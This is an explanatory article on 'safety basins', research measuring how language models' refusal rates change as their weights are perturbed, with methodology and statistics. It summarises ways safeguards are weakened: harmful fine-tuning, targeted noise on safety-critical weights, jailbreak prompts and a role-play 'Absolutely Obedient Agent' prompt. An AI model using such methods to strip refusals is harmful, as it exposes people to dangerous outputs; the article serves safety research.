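# Safety basins: how a language model's safety changes as its weights are moved

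## What does it mean to move a model through weight space?

A safety basin is a region around a language model's weights within which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Weights are the numbers, several billion in a typical model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model replies to a prompt. Researchers can also change them directly, by adding random noise to every weight or by blending the weights of two models, and then test whether the altered model still refuses. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for a pattern seen in four models, whose safety held steady under small random changes to the weights but dropped sharply under larger ones.

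Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, and modify it, even to remove its safeguards (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). Very little fine-tuning, meaning further training on a small set of examples, can be enough. In an experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples raised the share of its replies that were harmful from 1.8% to 88.8% (cited in Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*).

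### A model as a point

Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, each with seven large matrices, or tables, of weights. Four of the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and three are 4,096 by 11,008, according to *Compressing Large Language Models using Low Rank and Low Precision Decomposition* (2024). Together they hold 202 million weights per layer, or 6.48 billion in all 32 layers. The tables that convert words to numbers and back bring the model's total to about 6.7 billion.

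These weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, θ (theta). Each weight is one coordinate, so θ is a point in a space of 6.7 billion dimensions, called weight space. Any other setting of the same weights is another point in that space. Moving the model means adding a second list of the same length to the first, entry by entry. The result is a new model, which a researcher has to load and test like any other.

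Base models and aligned models are the two kinds of point in weight space that matter most here. A base model is the result of pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Given a harmful request, it may simply continue the text. An aligned model has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Developers usually label aligned models "chat" or "instruct".

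To measure safety, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and calculate the percentage it complies with. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), and lower is safer. Peng and colleagues used 80 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful instructions, and searched each reply for phrases typical of a refusal. They counted any reply without such a phrase as a successful attack, so 20 of these replies would give an ASR of 25%.

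Fine-tuning moves the model too, but the training data choose the route. At each step an optimiser computes how the error on a few examples would respond to a small change in each weight, and nudges the weights to reduce it. Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

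W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, against 16.8 million in W. The product BA, which LoRA adds to W, is still full-sized, so LoRA can change every entry of W but restricts the pattern of the change. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) works out the effect of adding noise to B and A instead of W. With noise matrices N_B and N_A, BA changes by B N_A + N_B A + N_B N_A. The size of this change depends on the adapter's weights and rank, so an experiment that adds noise to the adapter may move the model a different distance than one that adds noise to W at the same setting.

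*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one modification led to highly harmful answers while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

### Plotting safety along a line

No one can draw 6.7 billion dimensions, so researchers look at slices. The simplest slice is a straight line through θ:

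f(α) = S(θ + αd)

Here d is a direction, also a list of 6.7 billion numbers; α (alpha) is how far to go along it; and S is a safety measure, usually ASR. To draw the plot, a researcher picks a direction, builds the model θ + αd for a series of values of α, and tests each model on the same harmful requests. This plot is called a safety landscape. If the landscape stays level on both sides of α = 0, the slice runs through a basin.

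Peng and colleagues use the formula in two ways. To explore the surroundings of one model, they draw every entry of d at random from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). To move between two models, θ and θ′, they set d = θ′ − θ, so that α = 0 gives the first model, α = 1 gives the second, and α = 0.5 gives a model in which each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two models. For a base model and its aligned version, the alignment direction is the aligned weights minus the base weights.

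The letter α has two meanings. When a model is moved toward another model, α is the fraction of the way it has gone, however far apart the two are. When a model is moved in a random direction, α is the size of the step relative to the model's own weights.

A second direction turns the line into a surface, f(α, β) = S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂). With the 20 steps per axis that Peng and colleagues use, a line requires evaluating about 20 models and a surface about 400.

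### Why researchers rescale the direction layer by layer

Noise of the same absolute size can break one network sooner than another even if the first is no more fragile. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) showed why, using networks built from rectified units, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. In these networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any output. If the weights in both layers started near 0.1, they are now near 1 and 0.01. Noise of 0.05, which was half the size of a typical weight in both layers, is now a twentieth of that size in the first and five times that size in the second. Plots of how the loss changes as noise is added will therefore differ between the original and rescaled networks, even though both compute the same function.

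Current language models mostly use other units, but their weights can also be changed without changing the output. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, describes one way to do this, which is to multiply a channel's scaling factor in a normalisation step by a constant and divide the matching columns of the next matrices by it. Reordering a layer's internal units also leaves the output the same, as long as the next matrix follows the new order. When Wang reordered the 8,960 units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the block's outputs changed by less than 0.00001. But the cosine similarity between the block's matrices and those of the instruct version fell from about 1.000 to 0.002, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So two points can be far apart in weight space and be the same model in practice. Distance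 is most informative between models that share an origin, because fine-tuning tends to leave the units in the same order.

For the problem of scale, the usual remedy is to stretch or shrink the random direction until it matches the model, one layer at a time:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

The subscript i is the layer, and ‖·‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing dᵢ by its norm gives it length 1, and multiplying by ‖θᵢ‖ gives it the length of that layer's weights. With this scaling, α = 0.1 means a change one tenth as large as the weights in every layer. Without it, the noise would be much larger relative to the weights in some layers than in others. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted distributions to the weights of twelve models and found that the weights' typical magnitude varies more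 than tenfold across model families and layers.

Peng and colleagues use this layer-wise formula. Li and colleagues preferred a finer one, which matches the norm separately for the weights that feed each neuron. In their image classifiers, flatness measured with the finer formula tracked error on new data more closely, while the layer-wise formula made at least one network look flatter than another with lower error. Rescaling removes an obvious distortion, but the apparent width of a basin still depends partly on the rescaling method.

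### Converting between the two scales

Some studies skip the rescaling and add noise with the same standard deviation, σ (sigma), to every weight. Chen and colleagues, for instance, report results at σ = 0.01. To compare the two conventions one needs the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the weights in a layer: square them, take the average, then the square root. A layer with n weights of RMS size r has norm r√n. The rescaled random direction has the same norm and the same number of entries, so its entries also have RMS size r, and multiplying by α gives

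σ = α · r

In a layer where r = 0.02, α = 0.25 means a typical change of 0.005 per weight. A σ of 0.01 corresponds to α = 0.5 in that layer, α = 1 in a layer where r = 0.01, and α = 0.2 where r = 0.05. Because the same σ corresponds to a different α in each layer, no exact conversion exists for a whole model.

The value 0.02 is a convenient round figure. It is the default starting spread for Llama weights in the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and for most modules of the GPT-2 model trained in *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Training then changes the spread. In that GPT-2 run, it grew sharply in the attention matrices of the lower layers within the first few thousand steps. A single RMS value is still a reasonable summary of the weights in most matrices. *WaterSIC* (2026), a study of model compression, compared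 the weights of several Llama models with standard distributions and found most matrices close to Gaussian, apart from some in the attention mechanism.

We can judge whether α = 0.25 is a large move by comparing it with how far training moves a model's weights. Wang measured the distance between eight instruct models and their base models, relative to the size of the base weights. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) covers fine-tuning done after instruct training or in place of it. It reports a relative distance for Qwen models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The two measures are defined similarly enough for a rough comparison.

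| Move | Relative size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, two Qwen2.5 models | about 0.0014 | *Sparse but Critical* |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same two models | 0.003 and 0.009 | *Sparse but Critical* |
| Base to instruct, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | Wang |
| Base to instruct, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | Wang |
| Base to instruct, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | Wang |
| Long further pretraining on code or mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 or more | Wang |

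By this measure, α = 0.25 is very large. It is more than five times the distance from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to its instruct version, and well over a hundred times the distance that reinforcement learning moved the Qwen models. Training changes a model's behavior with far shorter moves than the random ones in these plots, so length cannot explain the difference between their effects, and direction must matter a great deal.

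### Random directions are almost perpendicular

In two dimensions, a randomly chosen arrow often points roughly along any line one cares to name. In billions of dimensions it practically never does. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures their overlap: 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line, 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in n dimensions, with n large, the expected absolute value of the cosine is about

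√(2 / (πn))

Goldstein and Studer (2016) prove the underlying result in *PhaseMax*, and Li and colleagues brought it into the study of landscapes. We can rotate the axes so that one of the two arrows lies along the first axis. If the other arrow has length 1, its first coordinate is then the cosine. The squares of its n coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n, and a typical coordinate has size 1/√n. For large n the coordinate follows a bell curve very closely, and the mean absolute value of a bell curve is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

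With n = 100 the expected overlap is 0.08. With n = 6.7 billion it is about 0.00001, which puts the angle within a thousandth of a degree of a right angle. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the two random axes of a surface plot as perpendicular without correcting them. Directions between trained models may not be close to perpendicular, so when the researchers plot a surface through three models, they first subtract from the second direction the part that lies along the first.

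The same arithmetic limits what a plot along random directions can show. A random step's component along any direction fixed in advance, such as the alignment direction, is only about one part in 100,000 of the step's length. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they plotted a network's path during training on two random axes, which captured almost none of the motion. Two axes computed from the path itself captured between 40% and 90% of the variation.

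### Steep and flat directions

Li and colleagues credit Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with an early definition of flatness as the size of the connected region around a trained network in which the error stays low. A safety basin applies the same idea to a safety measure instead of the error. Curvature is a more local property that describes how quickly the slope changes as one moves away from a point. For example, a narrow valley has high curvature across it and low curvature along its floor.

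For language models a natural quantity to track is the change in the probabilities that the model gives to its possible replies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only when they agree. Since zero is its lowest value, it has no slope at the starting point, and for small moves curvature decides how fast it grows. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, build their theory of safety loss on the resulting approximation:

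change ≈ ½ dᵀFd

Here d is the whole displacement, including its length, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. Multiplying each entry of F by the two entries of d that belong to its row and column, then adding up the results, gives dᵀFd. This number is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the model's own replies changes along d. If moving along d hardly affects those probabilities, the number is close to zero and the direction is flat. Springer and colleagues compute F over prompts that concern one skill, such as refusing, so that its steep directions are the ones that matter for that skill.

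An example with only two weights makes this concrete. Let F have 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula becomes

½ (100 d₁² + 0.01 d₂²)

A step of 0.1 in the first weight gives a change of 0.5. The same step in the second gives 0.00005, ten thousand times less, so the weights can move a hundred times further along this flat direction before the model changes by the same amount. In a real model, the steep directions are usually combinations of many weights, known as the leading eigenvectors of F. The approximation holds only for small moves. It also describes changes in probabilities, whereas ASR is based on whole replies, so the weights can move some distance, shifting the probabilities, before any refusal turns into compliance.

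With two weights, a random step usually moves partly in the steep direction, so a step of 0.1 along the diagonal still gives a change of 0.25. But with n weights, Springer and colleagues show that the expected change from a random step of length η (eta) is η²/(2n) times the sum of all n curvatures, so for a given length it depends only on the average curvature. Suppose one direction out of 6.7 billion has curvature 100 and all the others are flat. A step of 0.1 along the steep direction still changes the model by 0.5, while a random step of the same length changes it, on average, by less than a billionth.

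## What is a safety basin, and how was it found?

If steep directions are rare, a small random change to the weights should leave a model's refusals intact. But fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training, so it seemed possible that a small change in any direction would make an aligned model unsafe. Peng and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and IBM, began to doubt this when they moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat a short way toward those of its base model and found no change in its safety. They then tested random directions on four models and presented the results at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024.

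### The experiment

The four models were Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 from Mistral AI, and Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which the research group LMSYS made by fine-tuning the Llama 2 base model. The researchers ran each with its default system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message, except for Llama 3, which had none. They gave it Llama 2's prompt, which contains instructions to be helpful and to avoid harmful or illegal content.

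For each model, the researchers drew a random direction, rescaled it layer by layer, and built perturbed copies at 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5. Every copy answered the first 80 of the 520 requests in AdvBench's list of harmful behaviors. Testing one direction therefore takes about 1,600 replies, and testing a grid over two random directions takes about 32,000. The sampling settings made each copy always pick its most probable next word, so replies to the same request could differ only because the weights had changed.

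The researchers had many replies to check, so they searched for refusal phrases, which was faster than having another model read each reply. They cited an earlier comparison in which keyword search and GPT-4 gave similar results when used to judge which replies were harmful.

The result along a single random direction could be a fluke, so the researchers tried eight directions on Llama-2-7B-chat. The average safety of the copies along three of them was already close to the average along all eight.

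### A flat floor with steep sides

In all four models, ASR stayed near its original level for small values of α and then rose abruptly, almost like a step. On a surface plot, this looks like a basin with a low, flat floor and steep walls.

The basins differed in width and depth even though the four models were almost equally safe before any noise was added. Across all 520 AdvBench requests, the keyword search counted one successful attack on the unmodified Llama 2 (an ASR of 0.19%), two on Llama 3 (0.38%), six on Mistral (1.15%) and thirteen on Vicuna (2.5%). Testing perturbed copies separated the models more clearly than testing the originals. Averaged over the copies, Llama 3 was safest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna.

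Peng and colleagues also published Llama-2-7B-chat's replies to two prompts at five points along one random direction. One prompt was a harmful request from AdvBench, and the other was a simple sum with the answer $12,000.

| α | Request for a tutorial on making and spreading viruses | Sum about a startup's spending |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Broken text | Broken text |
| −0.25 | Begins the tutorial | Correct answer |
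| 0 | Refuses | Correct answer |
| 0.25 | Refuses | Complains that the question is unclear |
| 0.5 | Broken text | Broken text |

At α = −0.25 the model could still do arithmetic and write fluently, but it no longer refused. At α = 0.25 it refused but got the arithmetic wrong. So the basin need not be symmetrical, and a model can leave it and still be useful to an attacker. The broken text at both ends contains no refusal phrase, so the keyword search also counts it as a successful attack. On three tests of school and university knowledge, the same model's scores changed more gradually as α grew.

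### A formal definition

Peng and colleagues described the basin in words and pictures. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, wrote it as a set:

B = {θ : S(θ) ≤ S_threshold, θ connected to θ_align}

Here θ_align is the aligned model, S is the attack success rate, and S_threshold is the highest rate that still counts as safe. "Connected" means that some path from the aligned model to θ passes only through models whose attack success rate is at or below S_threshold.

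Suppose the threshold is 10%, and that along a line through an aligned model, ASR is 1% at α = 0, 3% at α = 0.2, 95% at α = 0.3 and 4% at α = 0.45. The model at 0.2 is in the basin if ASR stays below 10% all the way from 0 to 0.2. The model at 0.45 is also below the threshold, but the line from 0 to 0.45 passes through the unsafe model at 0.3. The model at 0.45 is therefore in the basin only if another path through weight space connects it to the aligned model and keeps ASR below 10% throughout. A plot of one line can't show whether such a path exists.

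By definition, a safety basin doesn't need a flat floor or steep walls. A region where ASR climbed slowly from 1% to 10% would also qualify. The steepness is an experimental finding, and it means the choice of threshold matters little. If ASR jumps from 3% to 95% within a short distance, thresholds of 10% and 50% put the edge in nearly the same place.

A basin can also be much wider in one direction than in another. *AsFT* (2025) defines a "narrow safety basin" with a much looser limit along the alignment direction than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. *LoX* (2025) plots the region around an aligned Llama-2-7B along two directions taken from training, and shows the model in a narrow valley that even harmless fine-tuning can push it out of. Peng and colleagues measured the width in a typical random direction, so the nearest unsafe model may be closer than that width suggests.

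### Other judges, other requests and a larger model

The step might have come from the list of refusal phrases or from a peculiarity of the 80 requests. To test this, Peng and colleagues replaced the keyword search with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. They also replaced AdvBench with POSE, a set of harmful requests covering 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. POSE came from the researchers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples.

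Peng and colleagues found a similar basin with both judges on both sets of requests. This is good evidence that the shape does not depend on one word list, though they ran these checks only on Llama-2-7B-chat. They also plotted Llama-2-13B-chat, whose basin was wider than the 7B model's.

### The system prompt changes the basin

A model's replies depend on its system prompt as well as its weights, so Peng and colleagues repeated the measurement with different system prompts. They used six models, adding Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Vicuna-7B-v1.3 to the original four. One test removed the prompt, another replaced it with a role-play prompt telling the model it was now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and a third gave every model Llama 2's prompt.

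The scores below are VISAGE scores. VISAGE is the average of 100 minus the ASR over the perturbed copies, excluding any copy with an ASR of 100%. A higher score means the model is safer.

| Model | Default prompt | Llama 2's prompt | Role-play prompt | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 | 80.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none exists | 90.40 | 78.40 | 81.10 |
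| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 | 20.78 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 | 56.13 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 | 73.56 |

Removing the prompt lowered Mistral v0.1's score the most, from 74.11 to 20.78, so the copies included in the average then had a mean ASR of about 79%. Llama 2's score fell by less than five points, from 85.32 to 80.68. Much of the safety that seemed to come from Mistral's weights therefore came from the prompt, while Llama 2 would have refused most requests without it.

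Small differences in the table are less reliable. The paper gives Vicuna v1.5 a score of 77.37 here but 73.26 elsewhere, and doesn't explain the difference. If two measurements of one model can differ by four points, Llama 2's loss and its slight gain from the role-play prompt may both be partly noise. The drop in Mistral v0.1 is far too large to be explained this way.

Peng and colleagues conclude that Llama 2's prompt "universally enhances safety across models". In their results, this holds for all six models when the comparison is with no prompt, but not when it is with each model's default prompt. Switching from the default prompt to Llama 2's lowered Mistral v0.2's score from 82.04 to 73.69 and Vicuna v1.3's from 82.03 to 80.18.

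In one plot of Vicuna without its system prompt, the unmodified model sits on a small peak of ASR rather than in a basin, and some slightly perturbed copies refuse more often than it does. Peng and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's training rarely included conversations with an empty system prompt, so its refusals were never tuned for that case. S in the definition above depends on the prompt as well as the requests, so the same weights can lie in a deep basin under one prompt and in hardly any basin under another.

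### Jailbreak prompts often fail on perturbed copies

AdvBench requests are blunt, whereas jailbreaks are prompts crafted to get past a model's refusals. Peng and colleagues wanted to know whether jailbreaks that work on an aligned model also work on models with nearby weights. They took these from JailbreakBench, a public collection that had gathered them from two automated attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. PAIR has a second language model keep rewriting the request until it succeeds.

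The collection held only six prompts that had succeeded against Llama 2. Four of them worked when the researchers tried them on the unmodified model, an attack success rate (ASR) of 66.67%, but the ASR was far lower on some slightly perturbed copies. Vicuna's response to its own set of jailbreaks was similarly sensitive to noise. Using Llama 2's system prompt with Vicuna made the model and its perturbed copies safer overall.

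With only six prompts, a single reply changes the ASR by 17 points, so the Llama 2 curve can show that jailbreaks are sensitive to noise but not how sensitive. The result is plausible because an attack such as GCG tunes its string against one exact set of weights, and a small change to those weights can stop the string from working. Refusing a blunt request doesn't depend on the weights that precisely, so noise that breaks a jailbreak can leave ordinary refusals intact.

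This suggests a simple defense, adding a little random noise to the weights before each reply. Peng and colleagues call it naive and point out that an attacker could search for a prompt that works on the aligned model and on several perturbed copies at once. They tested neither the defense nor the counterattack. The defense would also help only where a company runs the model on its own computers, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the noise.

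### Has anyone found basins in newer models?

The closest independent replication is by Chen and colleagues, who tested the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B model from Mistral. As they added more noise to the weights, safety on AdvBench again stayed nearly constant at first and then dropped suddenly. They did not rescale the noise for each layer, so this pattern does not seem to depend on the rescaling formula. The Mistral model's basin was much narrower than the other two.

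Chen and colleagues also estimated what share of random directions behave this way. For Qwen2.5-7B, they counted a direction as a success only if the perturbed model's safety score did not drop at all. They then used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower bound on the true proportion of successes from the number in their sample. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions were successes at a noise scale of σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02.

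The basin's width is less certain than its existence. In a table for the same model, the safety score stays perfect only up to a noise scale of 0.001, and the model has lost its coding ability by 0.006. Both scales are standard deviations of the noise added to each weight, so it is hard to see how a scale of 0.01 could leave safety unchanged in nearly all directions.

Across six Qwen2.5 models, Chen and colleagues found that models with more weights had wider basins. The 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, which is consistent with the wider basin of Llama-2-13B-chat. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and its performance changed smoothly as the noise grew. Peng and colleagues, who called the basin universal, tested only models with at least 7 billion weights.

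Bach and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B again with a stricter procedure, averaging over 100 random directions instead of three and using Llama Guard 3, a newer version of Meta's classifier, as the judge. The aligned models scored 78.5 and 67.7 on the VISAGE scale. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because Bach and colleagues chose a different range of α for each model. Their plot for Qwen does show a wide basin around the aligned model. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025), from largely the same group, also found basins around fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and their widths depended on the fine-tuning method.

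These recent papers measured basins in models from 2024, and there is little evidence about newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each word through only a few of them. Random noise might do less harm in such a model, because much of it lands on experts that a given reply never uses. Or it might do more harm, because it can disturb the choice of experts. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), by Qi, Wu and colleagues, a different team from the one that fine-tuned GPT-3.5, comes closest to testing this.

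Their mixture-of-experts model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion for each word. When they added noise to a random 5% of the weights, ASR on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose only from 3.2% to 4.2%. When they added it to the 5% of weights that their method rated most important for safety, ASR rose to 36.2%. The pattern was similar in Llama-3-70B, a dense model. Noise on a random 5% of its weights raised ASR from 16.2% to 18.2%, and noise on the selected 5% raised it to 67.2%.

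This result fits the idea that most random changes to the weights have little effect on refusals. Qi and colleagues varied how many weights received noise but did not increase the noise until safety collapsed, so their result is not a safety landscape. It cannot show whether safety stays level and then drops sharply, or how far the weights can move before it drops.

No one appears to have published a full landscape for a mixture-of-experts model, or for a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Results from ordinary chat models may not carry over to reasoning models. Noise could alter any of hundreds of steps before the model refuses or complies, but the extra steps might also let it recover.

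## How much of the picture comes from the way it is measured?

To measure a safety basin, a researcher has to choose how to score replies, how many requests to send, how many directions to move the weights in and how to scale the noise. These choices can change the plot even when the models are the same. Some of the effects are too small to matter, but others could shift the basin's edge or make a smooth change in the model's behavior look like an edge.

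### Unsafe replies and broken replies

Peng and colleagues used a keyword search that counts both a working virus tutorial and a string of disconnected words as successful attacks. If the model produced only broken text wherever the attack success rate was high, the "safety" basin would just be the region in which the model works at all.

Peng and colleagues tested this possibility with perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts a text and is usually low for fluent writing. They calculated it for copies of Llama-2-7B-chat perturbed along one random direction, using the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions for chatbots. Perplexity stayed low even where ASR was high, and rose only when α went beyond about 0.4 on either side. So between the basin's edge and about 0.4, the model writes fluently but no longer refuses. From 0.4 to 0.5 on each side, the outer fifth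 of the plotted range, the model no longer writes fluently.

This is reasonable evidence that a truly unsafe region lies outside the basin, but it comes from one model and one direction. The paper doesn't specify whether perplexity was measured on the prompts or the replies, and a model stuck repeating one phrase can also have low perplexity on its own output. Fluency is also a weak test of usefulness. The copy at α = 0.25 wrote good English but failed a simple sum, so a fluent tutorial from a perturbed model may contain steps that don't work.

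Keyword judging can also make a model look safer than it is. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) notes that the list of refusal phrases varies from paper to paper. Its own list includes "As a language model", but a reply can open with those words and then comply. Peng and colleagues found another false refusal when they gave the Llama 2 base model the chat model's template. The base model repeated the system prompt, and the keyword search counted the prompt's wording as a refusal.

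A better plot would have separate curves for refusals, compliant replies and broken replies. Combining the keyword search with a classifier such as Llama Guard comes close to this. The classifier checks for harmful content, so it should pass most gibberish as safe, whereas the keyword search counts it as unsafe. A reply with no refusal phrase is probably unsafe if the classifier flags it and probably broken, evasive or harmless if it doesn't. Peng and colleagues ran both methods on Llama-2-7B-chat but plotted the results separately.

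Broken copies can also distort the VISAGE score, because it leaves out any copy with an ASR of exactly 100%. Suppose 12 of 20 copies refuse all 80 requests and the other eight refuse none. Those eight are left out, and the score is the maximum of 100. If each of the eight happens to produce a refusal phrase in one response, its ASR is 98.75%, so it is included and the score falls to 60.5. The number of requests also affects whether a copy is left out. A copy of Llama 2 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples had an ASR of 100% on the first 80 AdvBench requests but 95.4% on all 520.

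### Does yes-or-no scoring create the edge?

Bach and colleagues treat the basin's sharp edge as an established finding. They infer that one large update to the weights is particularly dangerous, while many small updates might stay inside the basin. But the plot can show a sharp edge even if the model changes gradually.

A plot of safety can show a sudden drop even when the model's probabilities change at a constant rate. For example, a model might have only two possible replies to a request, a refusal and a compliant answer, with the probability of refusal falling evenly from 100% to 0% as α rises from 0 to 0.5. If the researcher always takes the more probable reply, the model refuses below α = 0.25 and complies above it. At α = 0.2 the plot would show perfect safety, but a researcher who sampled replies according to their probabilities would get a compliant answer 40% of the time.

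Peng and colleagues took the most probable word at each step, but chatbots often sample their words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt. The average rate was 19.4% at temperature 1, where the model samples words according to their probabilities. At temperature 0, which should make the model choose the most probable word, the rate was still 7.8%. In the median of the 454 prompt-and-model pairings where the model complied at least once, an attacker would need an average of only two tries to get a compliant reply. A copy near the edge of a basin could therefore pass a single test and still be quite unsafe in use.

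The scoring method affects the shape of the curve. The most direct evidence comes from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an earlier version of the study that found basins in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found basins on benchmarks where the model writes an answer that either passes or fails, but a smooth curve when they scored models by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to a fixed text.

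Chen and colleagues reply that the basin is more than a product of thresholding, and they also examine the text that perturbed models write when they always choose the most probable word. *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, the version of the study presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, describes models inside a basin as performing almost identically. If the answers barely change across the basin's floor, then the floor is a real feature of what a user would see at that setting. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because choosing the most probable word is itself a threshold. The probabilities can change a lot before a different word becomes the most probable.

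The number of requests that switch together is a stronger reason to think that scoring alone doesn't create the edge. ASR averages 80 yes-or-no results, and each request can switch from refusal to compliance at its own value of α. If those values were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.4, ASR would rise gradually over that range. For it to jump from 3% to 95% between two neighboring points, about 74 of the 80 requests have to switch within that interval. Thresholding explains why each request switches suddenly, but not why so many switch at nearly the same α. They may do so because AdvBench's requests are all blunt and similar to one another, in which case a more varied set would give a gentler slope.

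Chen and colleagues say that Peng's group used likelihoods. That can't be true of the safety plots, which are based on keyword checks of written replies, but it might be true of the knowledge tests.

The spacing of the points limits what a plot can show about steepness. With 20 steps between −0.5 and 0.5, neighboring copies are about 0.05 apart, and the plotting software draws a straight line between them. By the measure of relative distance used earlier, 0.05 is slightly more than the distance from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to its instruct version. So a change that looks vertical on the plot could be gradual on the scale at which training moves a model. Testing more copies between the last safe point and the first unsafe one, with several sampled replies per request, would take little compute and show whether it is.

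### How far can 80 requests be trusted?

If a copy refuses all 80 requests, its measured ASR is 0%, but it might still comply with some of the requests that the researchers didn't send. Let p be the true share of such requests that it would comply with. The chance of seeing no compliance in n requests drawn at random is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest plausible p, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

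p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 80 requests produces a successful attack, the true attack success rate (ASR) could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence. With all 520 AdvBench requests, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. Showing that the true rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 requests with no successful attacks.

Uncertainty is larger on the slope. At a measured ASR of 50%, the 95% margin of error with 80 requests is about 11 percentage points either way. That is small compared with a jump from near zero to near 100%, so 80 requests are enough to show a large drop in safety. They are too few to rank two models whose floors differ by one or two percentage points.

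These calculations assume that the requests are a random sample, whereas Peng and colleagues used the first 80 on the list. Their results suggest that the first 80 are slightly more likely than the rest to get a harmful reply. Unmodified Vicuna-7B-v1.5 had an ASR of 5.0% on these 80 and 2.5% on all 520. Six models fine-tuned on harmful examples, three made from Llama 2 and three from Vicuna, also had higher ASRs on the first 80 than on all 520, by between 1.1 and 5.8 points.

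Testing 20 copies on the same 80 requests still samples only 80 requests. If none of them asks for help with stalking, for example, the plot gives no information about that kind of request at any value of α. Reusing the requests does make the copies easier to compare, because a difference between two copies can't come from one having received harder requests.

### How many random directions are enough?

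The same reasoning applies to directions. Suppose that a share q of all random directions show a basin. The chance that n independent directions all show one is qⁿ. If q is so low that this chance is below 5%, the result would be a surprising coincidence, and we can reject that value of q at 95% confidence. The lowest value that survives is

q = a^(1/n)

where a is the accepted risk of error, 0.05 for 95% confidence and 0.01 for 99%.

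| Directions tried, all showing a basin | Lower bound on q, 95% confidence | Lower bound on q, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 8 | 69% | 56% |
| 44 | 93% | 90% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

If three tested directions agree, a researcher can conclude only that at least 37% of all directions behave this way. To claim with 99% confidence that over 90% do, the researcher needs to test 44 directions with no exceptions, or 64 with one exception.

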